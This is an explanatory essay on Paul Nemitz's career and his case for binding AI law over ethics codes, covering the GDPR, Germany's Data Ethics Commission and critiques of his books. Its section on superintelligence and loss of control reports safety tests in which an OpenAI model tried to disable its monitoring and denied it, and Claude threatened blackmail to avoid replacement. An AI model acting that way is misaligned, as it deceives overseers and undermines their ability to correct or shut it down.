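# Paul Nemitz on constitutional democracy and the case for binding AI law

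## Who is Paul Nemitz, and what did he do in public office?

Paul Nemitz is a German lawyer, born in Bonn in 1962, who made his career at the European Commission, the European Union's executive. From 2011 to 2017 he ran the directorate responsible for data protection, which made him the Commission's lead official on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. He then advised the Commission on justice policy and digital technology until he retired in 2025. He still teaches, writes and speaks. His central position is that AI comes from companies with unprecedented power, and that only enforceable law, made by democratic legislatures, can govern what they build.

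### Some legal background

Nemitz argues from the idea of constitutional democracy, a system of government that combines democracy, the rule of law and human rights. In a democracy, lawmakers answer to voters. Under the rule of law, published rules bind everyone, including the government, and independent courts apply them. Human rights limit what even a majority may do to a person. Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls the three a "Trinitarian formula", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Mattias Kumm. He treats them as the supreme law, the measure for both every act of government and "societal reality". A constitution traditionally binds the state first, but anyone who also measures society by it can ask whether a private company's product is compatible with democracy.

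Binding law consists of rules that a legislature adopts and that authorities and courts enforce. An ethics code is a voluntary statement of principles by a company, a profession or an expert group, and no court enforces it. For example, a company that breaches the GDPR risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while one that ignores the guidelines on trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published in April 2019 risks embarrassment. The European Commission's White Paper on AI, *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), describes those guidelines as non-binding and reports that more than 350 organisations tested the checklist attached to them.

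The Commission proposes EU laws of the kind discussed here. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and steers it through the rest of the process. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive leaves each state to write its own statute. A Commission official can therefore greatly influence the first draft of a law but has no vote on the final text.

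### From the Legal Service to retirement

Nemitz studied law in Hamburg, passed the German state examinations for the judiciary, and took a master's degree in comparative law at George Washington University, according to AMLD's conference biography, *Paul Nemitz*. In the Commission's Legal Service he represented the Commission before the EU courts. He also worked in the private office of Poul Nielson, the commissioner for development, and in the departments for trade, transport and maritime affairs. His publications, listed on the College of Europe's page *Paul NEMITZ*, closely match these jobs. For about two decades he wrote on state aid, shipping, fisheries and the workings of the Commission itself, and artificial intelligence first appears in a title in 2018.

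He became Director for Fundamental Rights and Citizenship in 2011. Besides data protection, the post covered the free movement of people and children's rights, according to *Paul Nemitz*, a profile from those years by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 16 April 2017 he became Principal Adviser to the head of the same department, according to his European Commission CV, *Paul F. NEMITZ*. Most of his writing on AI dates from this second period, when he was still an official.

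Nemitz retired in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Paul Nemitz*. Many web pages are outdated and still list him as in office, including LSTS's *Paul Nemitz*, a profile at a Brussels university research group, which states that he "currently serves" as principal adviser. What he has published since retiring carries no official weight.

He remains a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school for future EU officials among others, where he teaches a seminar on AI law and data protection law. He is also a Social Democrat and a privacy campaigner. He sits on the media and internet policy committee of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) and helps govern NOYB ("None of Your Business"), a Vienna group that takes technology companies to court over privacy. His Commission CV lists a seat on the scientific council of the Foundation for European Progressive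 Studies (FEPS), a social-democratic think tank, but FEPS's current page, *Paul NEMITZ*, omits it, so he may have given it up. In March 2005 *Der Spiegel* reported that he would become economics minister of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, though no account of his career lists the post.

### What "GDPR architect" means

Nemitz was the lead Director for the GDPR. That title is more exact than the grander ones conference organisers like to give him, such as "architect", which is common, and "Godfather of the GDPR", which FutureLaw's *Paul Nemitz* uses. His directorate was in charge of the file inside the Commission, which meant preparing the text, clearing it with other departments and then defending it in negotiations with Parliament and the Council. In February 2012, weeks after the proposal came out, he explained it in an interview with Euronews (2012).

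Nemitz did not start the reform, which the Commission had planned in a policy paper in November 2010, before he became Director. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, had political responsibility for it. Much of its content was older. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who was Parliament's rapporteur, explained in an interview, HIIG's *Data protection for the digital age*, that the GDPR took its basic principles from the 1995 directive and from the fundamental right to data protection in European and national law.

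The Commission published its proposal on 25 January 2012. In *What drives the European Parliament?*, Moulonguet (2016) counted 3,998 amendments from members of Parliament. The lower figure in Horten (2013), *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments*, covers only those published with Albrecht's draft report in March 2013, which already filled 1,347 pages. Only members can table amendments, but outsiders suggested many of them. Danish shipowners were among the groups with concerns. Albrecht estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the outside influence came from a single industry, but he credited some companies with useful ideas on technical standards and on making privacy information understandable.

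The law's passage was still in doubt in the summer of 2013. Reding was looking for majorities in both Parliament and the Council when Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, as EUobserver's *2013* recounts. In March 2014 Parliament adopted its position by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. Its text raised the fines and was stricter than the Commission's in several places. Moulonguet tested six explanations for this strictness, using interviews with members, officials and lobbyists, and found that the rapporteur, Albrecht, and the civil liberties committee had the most influence. An assistant to one member thought that under another committee "very little rules on protection" would have survived. The study covers only Parliament, so it cannot measure how much of the Commission's draft lasted, but it does show that some of the rigour people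 credit to Nemitz came from Albrecht and the committee.

The Council, by contrast, pushed for flexibility and exemptions. Albrecht regretted that the law could pass only because member states kept the right to make their own rules in many areas. The Commission, Nemitz's side in the negotiations, also lost part of its proposal on who would enforce the law. Janciute's doctoral thesis, *EU politics and the making of the General Data Protection Regulation*, finds that the national data protection authorities gained powers at the expense of the role first planned for the Commission.

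Negotiators agreed on the GDPR on 15 December 2015, and Parliament gave its final approval on 14 April 2016. The regulation entered into force that May and has applied since May 2018. Nemitz worked on it from proposal to adoption, a period of more than four years, which is the best reason to call him an architect of the GDPR, although he was not the sole author of the draft, let alone the final law.

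In the same years he negotiated with the US government on the EU-US Privacy Shield. Adopted in 2016, it allowed American companies that signed up to a set of privacy principles to receive personal data from Europe. It replaced Safe Harbour, which the EU Court of Justice had annulled in 2015 in a case started by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. In July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, the Court struck down the Privacy Shield too, holding that US law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court.

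This is the clearest failure on Nemitz's record. The flaw was in American law, which the Commission's negotiators could not change, but the Commission had certified the protection as adequate and the Court found that it was not. (Schrems founded NOYB, the group Nemitz now helps to govern.) A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has since replaced the Shield.

### Germany's Data Ethics Commission

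On 18 July 2018 the German government set up the Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts, and gave it one year to propose ethical benchmarks and concrete measures for data, AI and automated decisions. Its members included Nemitz, the president of the Federation of German Industries, the head of the consumer organisations' federation, the federal data protection commissioner, the head of the country's main AI research centre, and professors of law, ethics and computer science. The panel delivered its opinion on 23 October 2019.

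Its members decided early on that AI was too narrow a subject. The ethical and legal questions are much the same for a simpler program that scores loan applicants, so they wrote about "algorithmic systems" in general. For these the Data Ethics Commission (2019) recommended a scale of five levels, on which the duties grow with the potential for harm:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
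|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond the ordinary quality rules for products |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use where justified |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, closer oversight, possibly through a live connection to the supervisory authority |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

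The level depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole, which may exceed the total harm to individuals. The panel added that it can matter whether the state or a company runs the system, and how much market power the company has. It wanted the entire system, including the people and training data involved, to be assessed from development to use.

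The panel wanted all this in a new EU regulation that would set general rules for every sector, with more detailed laws under it. It also said that regulation "cannot be replaced by ethical principles", especially where fundamental rights are at stake and the elected legislature must make the central decisions.

That last passage sounds much like Nemitz, and he did not learn the view on the panel. The journal accepted his 2018 paper, which makes the same case, on 14 August of that year, less than a month after the government set the panel up. But the opinion was a consensus document and does not attribute any recommendation to a single member. Other members could also have supplied the idea that parliament must itself decide what is essential to fundamental rights. It is standard German constitutional doctrine, and the panel had several professors of public law, one of them a judge at the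 Bavarian constitutional court. Nemitz also put his name to passages with a different emphasis, including a warning that overly rigid laws could stifle progress and a recommendation to explore forms of self-regulation. Only his membership and his assent can safely be traced to him, and the scale was the group's work.

Reactions were mixed. The German internet industry association eco (2019) spoke of "regulatory fantasies" that would slow digitalisation. Marit Hansen, a panel member and data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, told Fortune (2019) that regulation helps companies too, because they then know which guarantees to demand from suppliers. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas, with reservations.

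The German five-level scale, which runs from no regulation to a complete ban, probably influenced the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, the main policy paper on the way to the Act, describes the scale in a list of national initiatives that also includes a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme. It cites these initiatives to warn that separate national rules could fragment the EU market. It does not present the scale as a model, and its own plan separated only high-risk uses from the rest. The Act as adopted is closer to the German scale, since it too ranges from no special duties to outright bans. However, nothing in the White Paper shows that the drafters copied the scale, and nothing traces its influence on the Act to Nemitz personally.

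### The 2018 paper and the books

*Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* appeared in autumn 2018 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, as one of nine contributions to a theme issue on governing AI. The journal labelled it an opinion piece, so it presents an argument but no new data. Nemitz gave his Commission address but wrote in his own name, and the paper is not Commission policy.

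Nemitz wrote *Prinzip Mensch* (2020) with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer. In 2023 the two published *The Human Imperative*, which has the same subtitle in English. Nemitz's book with Matthias and Jürgen Pfeffer, *The Open Future and its Enemies*, came out in April 2026, with a German edition dated June 2026.

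## Why does he see the power of technology companies as a threat to democracy?

Nemitz considers the largest technology companies more dangerous than the oil trusts, press barons and telephone monopolies that democracies have lived with, because they hold several kinds of power at once. Much of his case for binding law depends on that claim.

### Four sources of digital power

In 2018 Nemitz traced the "digital power" of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon to four sources. The first is money, which the companies spend on lobbying, on buying start-ups that might have become rivals, and on gifts to schools, journalism courses, civil society groups and research, including on AI ethics. The second is control over the infrastructure of public debate, since no candidate can campaign without these companies' services and many younger citizens get their political news there. The third is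 profiling, in which the companies collect personal data and use it to predict behaviour. Facebook's head of AI research put the number of predictions at about 200 trillion a day. The fourth is dominance in AI. Some basic research is public, but the companies do the expensive work of turning it into products themselves, with more money than many states spend on similar research.

He insists on counting these together because each strengthens the others. For example, AI makes the profiles more useful, which strengthens the companies in the markets they already dominate and helps them enter new ones. His other reason is political. Politics, science, journalism and business have traditionally stayed independent of one another, but these companies are present in all of them, so the people who should be checking the companies may depend on them.

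His main figure for the damage to journalism was a forecast, reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2017, that Google and Facebook would take 84 per cent of that year's online advertising spending outside China. The two companies have since lost business to Amazon and others, and the research firm Insider Intelligence put their share of US online advertising at 48.4 per cent in 2022. But the money did not go back to newspapers. WARC, another research firm, estimated in 2025 that Google's parent Alphabet, Facebook's parent Meta and Amazon would take more than half of all advertising spending outside China, including print and television. These figures cover different markets, so they don't show a trend, but his conclusion about the damage to journalism has held up better than the 84 per cent figure.

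### The "lawless Internet"

Nemitz expects technology companies to treat AI law as they treated earlier law, so he spends several pages on the history of the internet. He begins with John Perry Barlow, an American internet activist, who presented his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* at the World Economic Forum in 1996. Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Business schools later taught disruption as a virtue, and in Nemitz's account companies applied this idea to the law as well. Facebook, for example, paid a fine of €110 million for giving the European Commission misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp.

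The Apple tax case is one of his stronger examples, though it was still unresolved when he used it. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2020, and in September 2024 the Court of Justice reversed the annulment in a final ruling that upheld the Commission's decision. But the Commission had found that Ireland gave Apple illegal aid through favourable tax rulings, and Ireland fought alongside Apple to defend them, so the case shows a state helping a company avoid the rules as much as a company defying them.

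Cambridge Analytica is weaker evidence of a threat to democracy than its fame suggests. The consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and offered political campaigns targeted advertising. This was a serious breach of privacy, but it is unclear whether the advertising moved many votes. When the British data protection regulator closed its investigation in 2020, it reported that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some of the firm's own staff doubted how well they worked.

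Google Spain is the case that matters most to Nemitz. A Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. Google replied that EU data protection law did not cover a search engine run from California. It also argued that it was not responsible for the processing because the engine indexed pages automatically, without distinguishing personal data from other data. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in May 2014. It held that Google came under EU law because it sold advertising through a Spanish subsidiary, and that it was responsible because it decided why and how the search engine processed data.

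Nemitz reads the judgment as generally barring companies from using an algorithm to avoid responsibility, and speculates that Google may already have been seeking a precedent for autonomous AI. The ruling is narrower, since it concerns data protection and does not settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Google's position was also more defensible than he allows, because the Court's advocate general, Niilo Jääskinen, had accepted much of it in 2013. A company that argues a doubtful point in court and then obeys the judgment is acting within the rule of law.

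"Lawless" is also too strong a word for the period. Google lost a court case in 2014 under a directive from 1995, and it won the American copyright case over Google Books, another of his examples. Legislators in Washington and Brussels deliberately exempted platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. Nemitz does blame legislators as well as companies, and his later account fits these facts better. *The Open Future and its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026) describes thirty years in which states subsidised the industry by under-regulating it and failed to enforce the laws they had.

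### From four sources to "AI dictatorship"

Nemitz's first two books with Matthias Pfeffer, *Prinzip Mensch* and its English version, *The Human Imperative*, widened the argument from companies to human self-determination. Both titles echo the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked people to take responsibility for the distant effects of technology. *The Human Imperative* lists eight sources of power and attributes them to a "technological-economic complex". It also led to the practical question of whether AI could support democracy if someone other than a few corporations developed it. One answer is the Council for European Public Space, a non-profit that one of the two writers founded. It wants a publicly funded network that carries professional journalism from all 27 member states, with machine translation, so that a Portuguese reader can follow a debate in Poland.

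The 2026 book is more pessimistic. Pfeffer and colleagues see AI and democracy as conflicting ways of governing, because AI concentrates data and calculates decisions from the past, while democracy divides power, requires reasons for decisions and allows corrections. They think the danger becomes acute when the technology's owners ally themselves with politicians who want to remove those democratic constraints. Their main examples are the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace the state with a monarchy run by a chief executive. Thiel has invested in Yarvin's company. Thiel's own company, Palantir, supplies software that US immigration officers use to find people.

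An "AI dictatorship" in this sense requires only "an alliance of super-rich companies with super-powerful states", not superintelligence. Surveillance would let such a regime detect opposition before it could organise, so Nemitz believes a democracy lost this way would be very hard to recover.

The book shows that such ideas have powerful supporters. It is less convincing when it treats Silicon Valley's beliefs as one ideology. It groups effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, with the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism. Yet many effective altruists want strict AI regulation, and Andreessen's manifesto lists concern with existential risk among its enemies. Nemitz's remarks suggest that the alliance may be opportunistic. In a May 2026 interview with Hendrix (*How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, 2026), he interpreted a recent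 OpenAI policy paper, which often mentions democracy, as preparation for life after Trump. Companies that change sides with the polls pose a different danger from committed enemies of democracy and are easier to regulate by law.

The authors think Europe's position makes all this worse. They put its dependence on the United States at 80 per cent across the technologies needed to create and run software, and call this more threatening than its dependence in defence. The figure looks too high for one country, since the European Commission's 2023 report on the "Digital Decade" gave "over 80%" as Europe's dependence on all foreign countries together.

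### Do OpenAI and Anthropic fit the thesis?

Neither company was on Nemitz's 2018 list. Both became leading AI developers without owning a search engine, a social network or an advertising business, which counts against the idea that the four kinds of power occur together.

But they needed computing power, and they turned to the incumbents for it. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is also an investor. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships gave the cloud companies certain control rights and returned much of their investment to them as cloud spending.

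OpenAI is also acquiring the sources of power it lacked. Users confide in ChatGPT and look for information there, and Pfeffer and colleagues complain that the company has added advertising despite earlier promises. New companies have thus reached the top of the industry more easily than Nemitz implied in 2018, but they have confirmed his view of where the power lies and have begun to combine its sources themselves.

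### ChatGPT and public debate

Nemitz told Hendrix in May 2026 that AI is taking over part of the media's work of preparing and distributing information. He dislikes campaigns for "trust in AI" and would rather teach children to question AI as they question the powerful. In the book published a month earlier, Pfeffer and colleagues warn that personal AI agents may give each user a different picture of the world, so that citizens lose the common facts they need for debate. They also worry that a model's operator decides how it talks about politics during fine-tuning, a late stage of training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly raised an alleged genocide of white South Africans with users who had not asked about it. Pfeffer and colleagues want companies to disclose their fine-tuning, and Nemitz also wants machines to identify themselves as machines.

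Some of the book's evidence for present harm is poor. The authors state that artificially generated posts that look deceptively authentic already make up more than half of the content on the internet, but the study they cite measured machine translation. They also write that generative AI flooded the 2024 elections with misinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* the authors quote with approval, examined 78 election deepfakes from that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They concluded that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

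Experiments on persuasion give Nemitz better support. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The more persuasive versions were also less accurate.

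Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most voters may never have with a chatbot, so effects in a real campaign could be much smaller.

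These results support the worry about fine-tuning, because whoever trains the model can make it more persuasive. They fit the 2018 argument less well, because Nemitz treats profiles as the key to manipulation, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual added little. They also found that a small, openly available model trained to persuade could match one of OpenAI's best. If so, breaking up the largest companies would not remove the danger.

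Pfeffer and colleagues object even to a chatbot that tries to reconcile people. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine", which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Jürgen Habermas objected, in a letter to one of the book's authors, that reaching agreement requires each person to take up the others' perspectives and perhaps revise their own, and that a machine has no perspective to revise. That is a good reason not to let software declare a consensus, but it is a weaker objection to the actual experiment, in which people wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and chose between them.

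### Superintelligence and loss of control

Pfeffer and colleagues call most talk of an imminent superintelligence that wipes out humanity a "diversionary tactic" because it draws attention away from the people who control AI today. But they write that two technical problems remain unsolved, and that it would be wrong to ignore them just because doomsayers raise them. The first is alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want, in keeping with their values and laws. The second is control, which means keeping AI open to human intervention and correction.

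As evidence, they describe two safety tests. In one, an OpenAI model learned that it faced monitoring and shutdown, tried to disable the monitoring program, and then denied it. In the other, Anthropic's Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The authors stress that this takes no will or consciousness, because staying switched on helps a system achieve its goal. The tests show this, but they were artificial. OpenAI reported that its model tried to disable the monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs, and Anthropic designed its scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

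Their theoretical argument is weaker. They hold that people could not control a superior machine "by definition", but a very capable system might still accept correction if its designers gave it the right aims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that defer to people when values conflict. The authors reply that this would require humanity to agree on its values and program them precisely. Russell's proposal is meant to avoid that requirement, because his machine starts out uncertain about what people want and keeps learning it from them.

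### Gödel, Turing and machine invention

Pfeffer and colleagues also want to prove that AI has limits no later version can overcome. They rely on two theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that is capable of basic arithmetic and has rules a machine could check leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

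The authors conclude that AI can never be infallible or fully predictable, because all AI runs on computers of the kind Turing described. This is correct, and it matters for regulation because no general test can tell, for every AI system, whether it will always behave well. Other conclusions do not follow. Engineers can prove that a particular program is correct, even though no method works for all programs. The authors claim that a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more fallible, but chess programs play better than any human and blunder less. The theorems also do not show that people are superior to machines, because nobody has shown that human reasoning escapes the same limits.

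The authors write that innovation "will remain unattainable for AI for the foreseeable future", and elsewhere that systems trained on averages can never match the inventive power of billions of different brains. About six months after publication, this turned out to be wrong for mathematics. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) relates in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and the Lean and Mathlib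 communities (November 2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument from averages overlooks how developers now train such systems. Besides imitating text, a model can try out solutions and learn from the ones that succeed, much as the chess and Go programs the authors describe did.

Nemitz could still defend a narrower position. He told Hendrix that mathematics does not explain which question a professor of mathematics chooses to ask next, and people did choose these famous conjectures. But that claim is about who sets the aims, and we can't infer from it what machines can discover once they have one.

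Most of the political argument does not need the mistaken claim. The four sources of power depend on money, data and infrastructure, and by the book's own account the "AI dictatorship" does not require a superior machine. Nemitz also argues that people should govern themselves because they have both the ability and the legitimacy to do so. The argument from ability now looks weaker, but the argument from legitimacy is unaffected, because citizens' right to vote does not depend on reasoning better than a computer. The mistake does most damage to the book's reassurance that language models will level off and that superintelligence is mainly a distraction. If machines can invent, their owners gain more power than the authors expected, and the control problem they left for later becomes more urgent.

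## Why does he want binding law instead of ethics codes?

The roboticist Alan Winfield had counted ten ethics codes for AI by the end of 2017, and in 2018 an EU expert group was about to write another. Nemitz thought it was time to decide which questions society could leave to ethics and which needed law.

### What the codes lack

He first objects that ethics codes lack democratic legitimacy because nobody elects the people who write them. A company that offers a code instead of a law therefore "cuts out democratic process".

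His second objection is that nobody can enforce a code. Companies and the public often want different things from AI, and a code relies on companies to act against their own interests voluntarily, whereas a court can order them to follow a law. Enforcement matters more as companies grow more powerful, so the argument depends heavily on his account of digital power.

The third objection concerns money. Nemitz calls it "a move of genius" that companies pay for work on AI ethics, because they appear well-meaning while the debate on legislation stalls. He accepts that many people in these companies mean well, and asks only that everyone in the debate disclose who funds them. But he names no law that ethics work delayed. In the EU, ethics work may even have helped legislation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi sat on the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines. His paper *The End of an Era*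 (Floridi, 2021) credits the group with the ethical framework for the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

Nemitz still sees two uses for ethics. Codes can suggest what a future law should contain, and companies can hold themselves to more than the law requires, as long as they also obey it. He objects to relying on ethics without law, saying in the Boston Global Forum's *The Human Imperative* (2023) that "we cannot leave AI to self-regulation and ethics alone".

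### The principle of essentiality

Almost any law has more legitimacy and is easier to enforce than almost any ethics code, so these advantages can't be used to decide when a legislature should act. Nemitz decides this with the principle of essentiality, a constitutional doctrine that requires parliament to settle a matter by law if it concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state.

Nemitz wants a new law only if a problem touches fundamental rights or an important interest of the state, and existing law doesn't already deal with it sufficiently and proportionately. AI that processes personal data clearly affects a fundamental right, but the GDPR covers it, so he saw no need for another law. A machine that poses as a person in a political debate distorts a discussion that democracy depends on. No law in 2018 required it to identify itself, so he wanted one. He left open whether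 existing law was adequate on liability for damage caused by autonomous AI, because the Commission was about to have experts study it. He would leave things like ethics training for engineers, beyond any legal duty, to the company.

Nemitz applies the doctrine slightly more broadly than it allows. German judges developed it to stop parliament from handing hard decisions to the executive, but a company that writes an ethics code is not using power that parliament handed over. In a 1991 case about lockouts, the German Constitutional Court held that the doctrine governs relations between the state and citizens, and did not oblige parliament to regulate a conflict between private parties of equal standing. Nemitz could plausibly answer that Google and its users are not of equal standing, but his argument would then depend on digital power again. Also, the answer to the first question is almost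 always yes, because nearly every use of AI on people affects some fundamental right, so distinguishing between uses depends mostly on the second question.

### Buildings, cars and seat belts

Nemitz finds it astonishing that supporters of AI law are on the defensive, since law has long governed other technologies. Architects learn the building code as students. A car model needs type approval, an official safety check, before it goes on the road. Industry and automobile clubs opposed the requirement to wear seat belts, which he says eventually halved traffic deaths.

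That last claim is too simple. A seat belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by nearly half, but safer roads and cars, better emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also reduced total deaths. West Germany's experience with seat belts would have been a better example for him. From 1976 people in the front seats had to wear one but faced no fine if they didn't, and about 60 per cent complied. In 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and compliance rose to about 90 per cent. The duty had not changed, so the difference came from enforcement.

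The analogies support the general point that law can make a dangerous technology safer without killing the industry, but they are less useful for deciding what an AI law should require. Everyone agrees that a building should not collapse, and engineers can calculate the load it will bear, but nobody can calculate a chatbot's effect on democracy in the same way. Developers also keep changing AI models after release, and people use them for purposes nobody tested. Even type approval can fail, as it did when Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software recognised the emissions test. Nemitz mentions this fraud himself, and an AI model may likewise behave differently when it detects a test. He also suggests borrowing from the rules for medicines. These fit AI better than the building code does because they require manufacturers to keep monitoring a product's effects after it goes on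 sale.

### Too slow, too vague, too rigid

Nemitz argues that good law can cover new technology without being updated, even if technology moves faster than legislatures, as opponents of AI law say. Such law can be technology-neutral, meaning that it states a duty in general terms and applies to whatever comes next. The GDPR, for instance, protects any data that can identify a person. In 2018 Facebook researchers released software that maps the human body from an image using some 5,000 points. If such software can recognise people from behind by their build and movement, data about body shape becomes personal data, and the GDPR covers it without being amended.

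A second objection to binding law is that its wording is too imprecise for complex technology. Nemitz attributes this objection to an engineer's view of the world. He answers that laws result from compromise, and that people apply them and judges settle disputes. He calls it "simply anti-democratic" to want law to be as exact as software or updated as often, because deliberation and fair procedure take time.

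He responds in much the same way to the charge that law is too rigid for an unpredictable technology, arguing that regulators and courts work out what general rules mean in new cases. He also recalls that lobbyists attacked drafts of the GDPR as both too vague and too prescriptive, and concludes that they only wanted to discredit it. That is unfair to some of them, because a long law can easily be too vague in one article and too prescriptive in another.

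### The first law for AI?

Nemitz calls the GDPR "the first piece of legislation for AI" because it already applies whenever AI processes personal data. It restricts decisions made solely by machines, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and requires developers to build in data protection from the start. The GDPR was not strictly the first, since the EU's 1995 data protection directive already had a rule on automated decisions, but it has proved as adaptable as he predicted. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to halt the chatbot in Italy, and OpenAI made changes before the service returned a month later. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In February 2025, it held that people can demand an intelligible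 explanation of how such a system used their data.

The same cases show that general wording can leave questions unsettled for a long time. Credit scoring was an obvious use of automated decisions in 1995, but the answer took 28 years. Different authorities can also interpret general wording differently. Martens (2025), in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, an analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, blames diverging interpretations by 27 national authorities for delaying several advanced AI models in the EU by nearly a year. The authorities disagreed over whether companies may train models on personal data that people have posted publicly. Martens attributes the delay to uncertainty rather than the cost of compliance, and doubts that more guidance would help, because it goes out of date too quickly.

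Nemitz wants parliament to decide essential questions, but he also wants laws that leave much to interpretation. German constitutional law offers a way to reconcile these aims. In its 1978 judgment on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the basic decision on nuclear power but may set safety standards in open terms, so that protection can keep pace with science. The GDPR arguably fails the first part of that test for AI, because the legislature never clearly decided whether companies may train models on everyone's public posts, which looks like a basic decision.

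### Enforcement, and the effects on firms

The GDPR's enforcement record is mixed. By January 2026 European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper. More than half came from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The largest fine was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But Nemitz's group NOYB calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only 1.3 per cent of cases ended in a fine. Some companies refuse to pay. Several authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, with little visible effect. In his March 2026 talks, *AI and Democracy* (Nemitz, 2026), Nemitz warned of laws "left unenforced by underfunded authorities" and called enforcement the "decisive weapon".

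Martens also holds, citing a review of the economic research, that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services, concentrated data in large firms and raised prices. Individual studies give an idea of the size of such effects:

| Researchers | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues (2022) | 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, 2016 to 2019 | About a third of apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half |
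| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) | Outside suppliers, such as advertising firms, used by more than 27,000 popular websites | Sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors a week after the law took effect, and concentration among suppliers rose 17 per cent |
| Demirer and colleagues (2024) | European and similar American customers of a large cloud provider, over seven years | European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing |

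These drawbacks are real, though not all of them are losses. The GDPR bars firms from keeping data they do not need, so a drop in storage is partly a sign that the law is working. None of the three studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained. The app study relies largely on comparing the store before and after the GDPR, so other changes at Google may explain some of the fall. In the website study, the overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, although they lasted among advertising firms.

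The rise in concentration is the most uncomfortable result for someone who wants law to restrain the largest companies, especially as Google and Facebook gained share. Nemitz had conceded in 2018 that binding law can suit dominant firms, because they are better placed to influence its content and because it keeps "free riding competitors and new market entrants in check". He presents this as a reason such firms might come to accept regulation, but says little about the risk that it entrenches them. Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread the cost of a legal department over hundreds of millions of users. His case for the GDPR as a model would be stronger if he paired it with lighter duties for small firms, or with competition law, which he does support in his later talks.

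### Does regulation hold Europe back?

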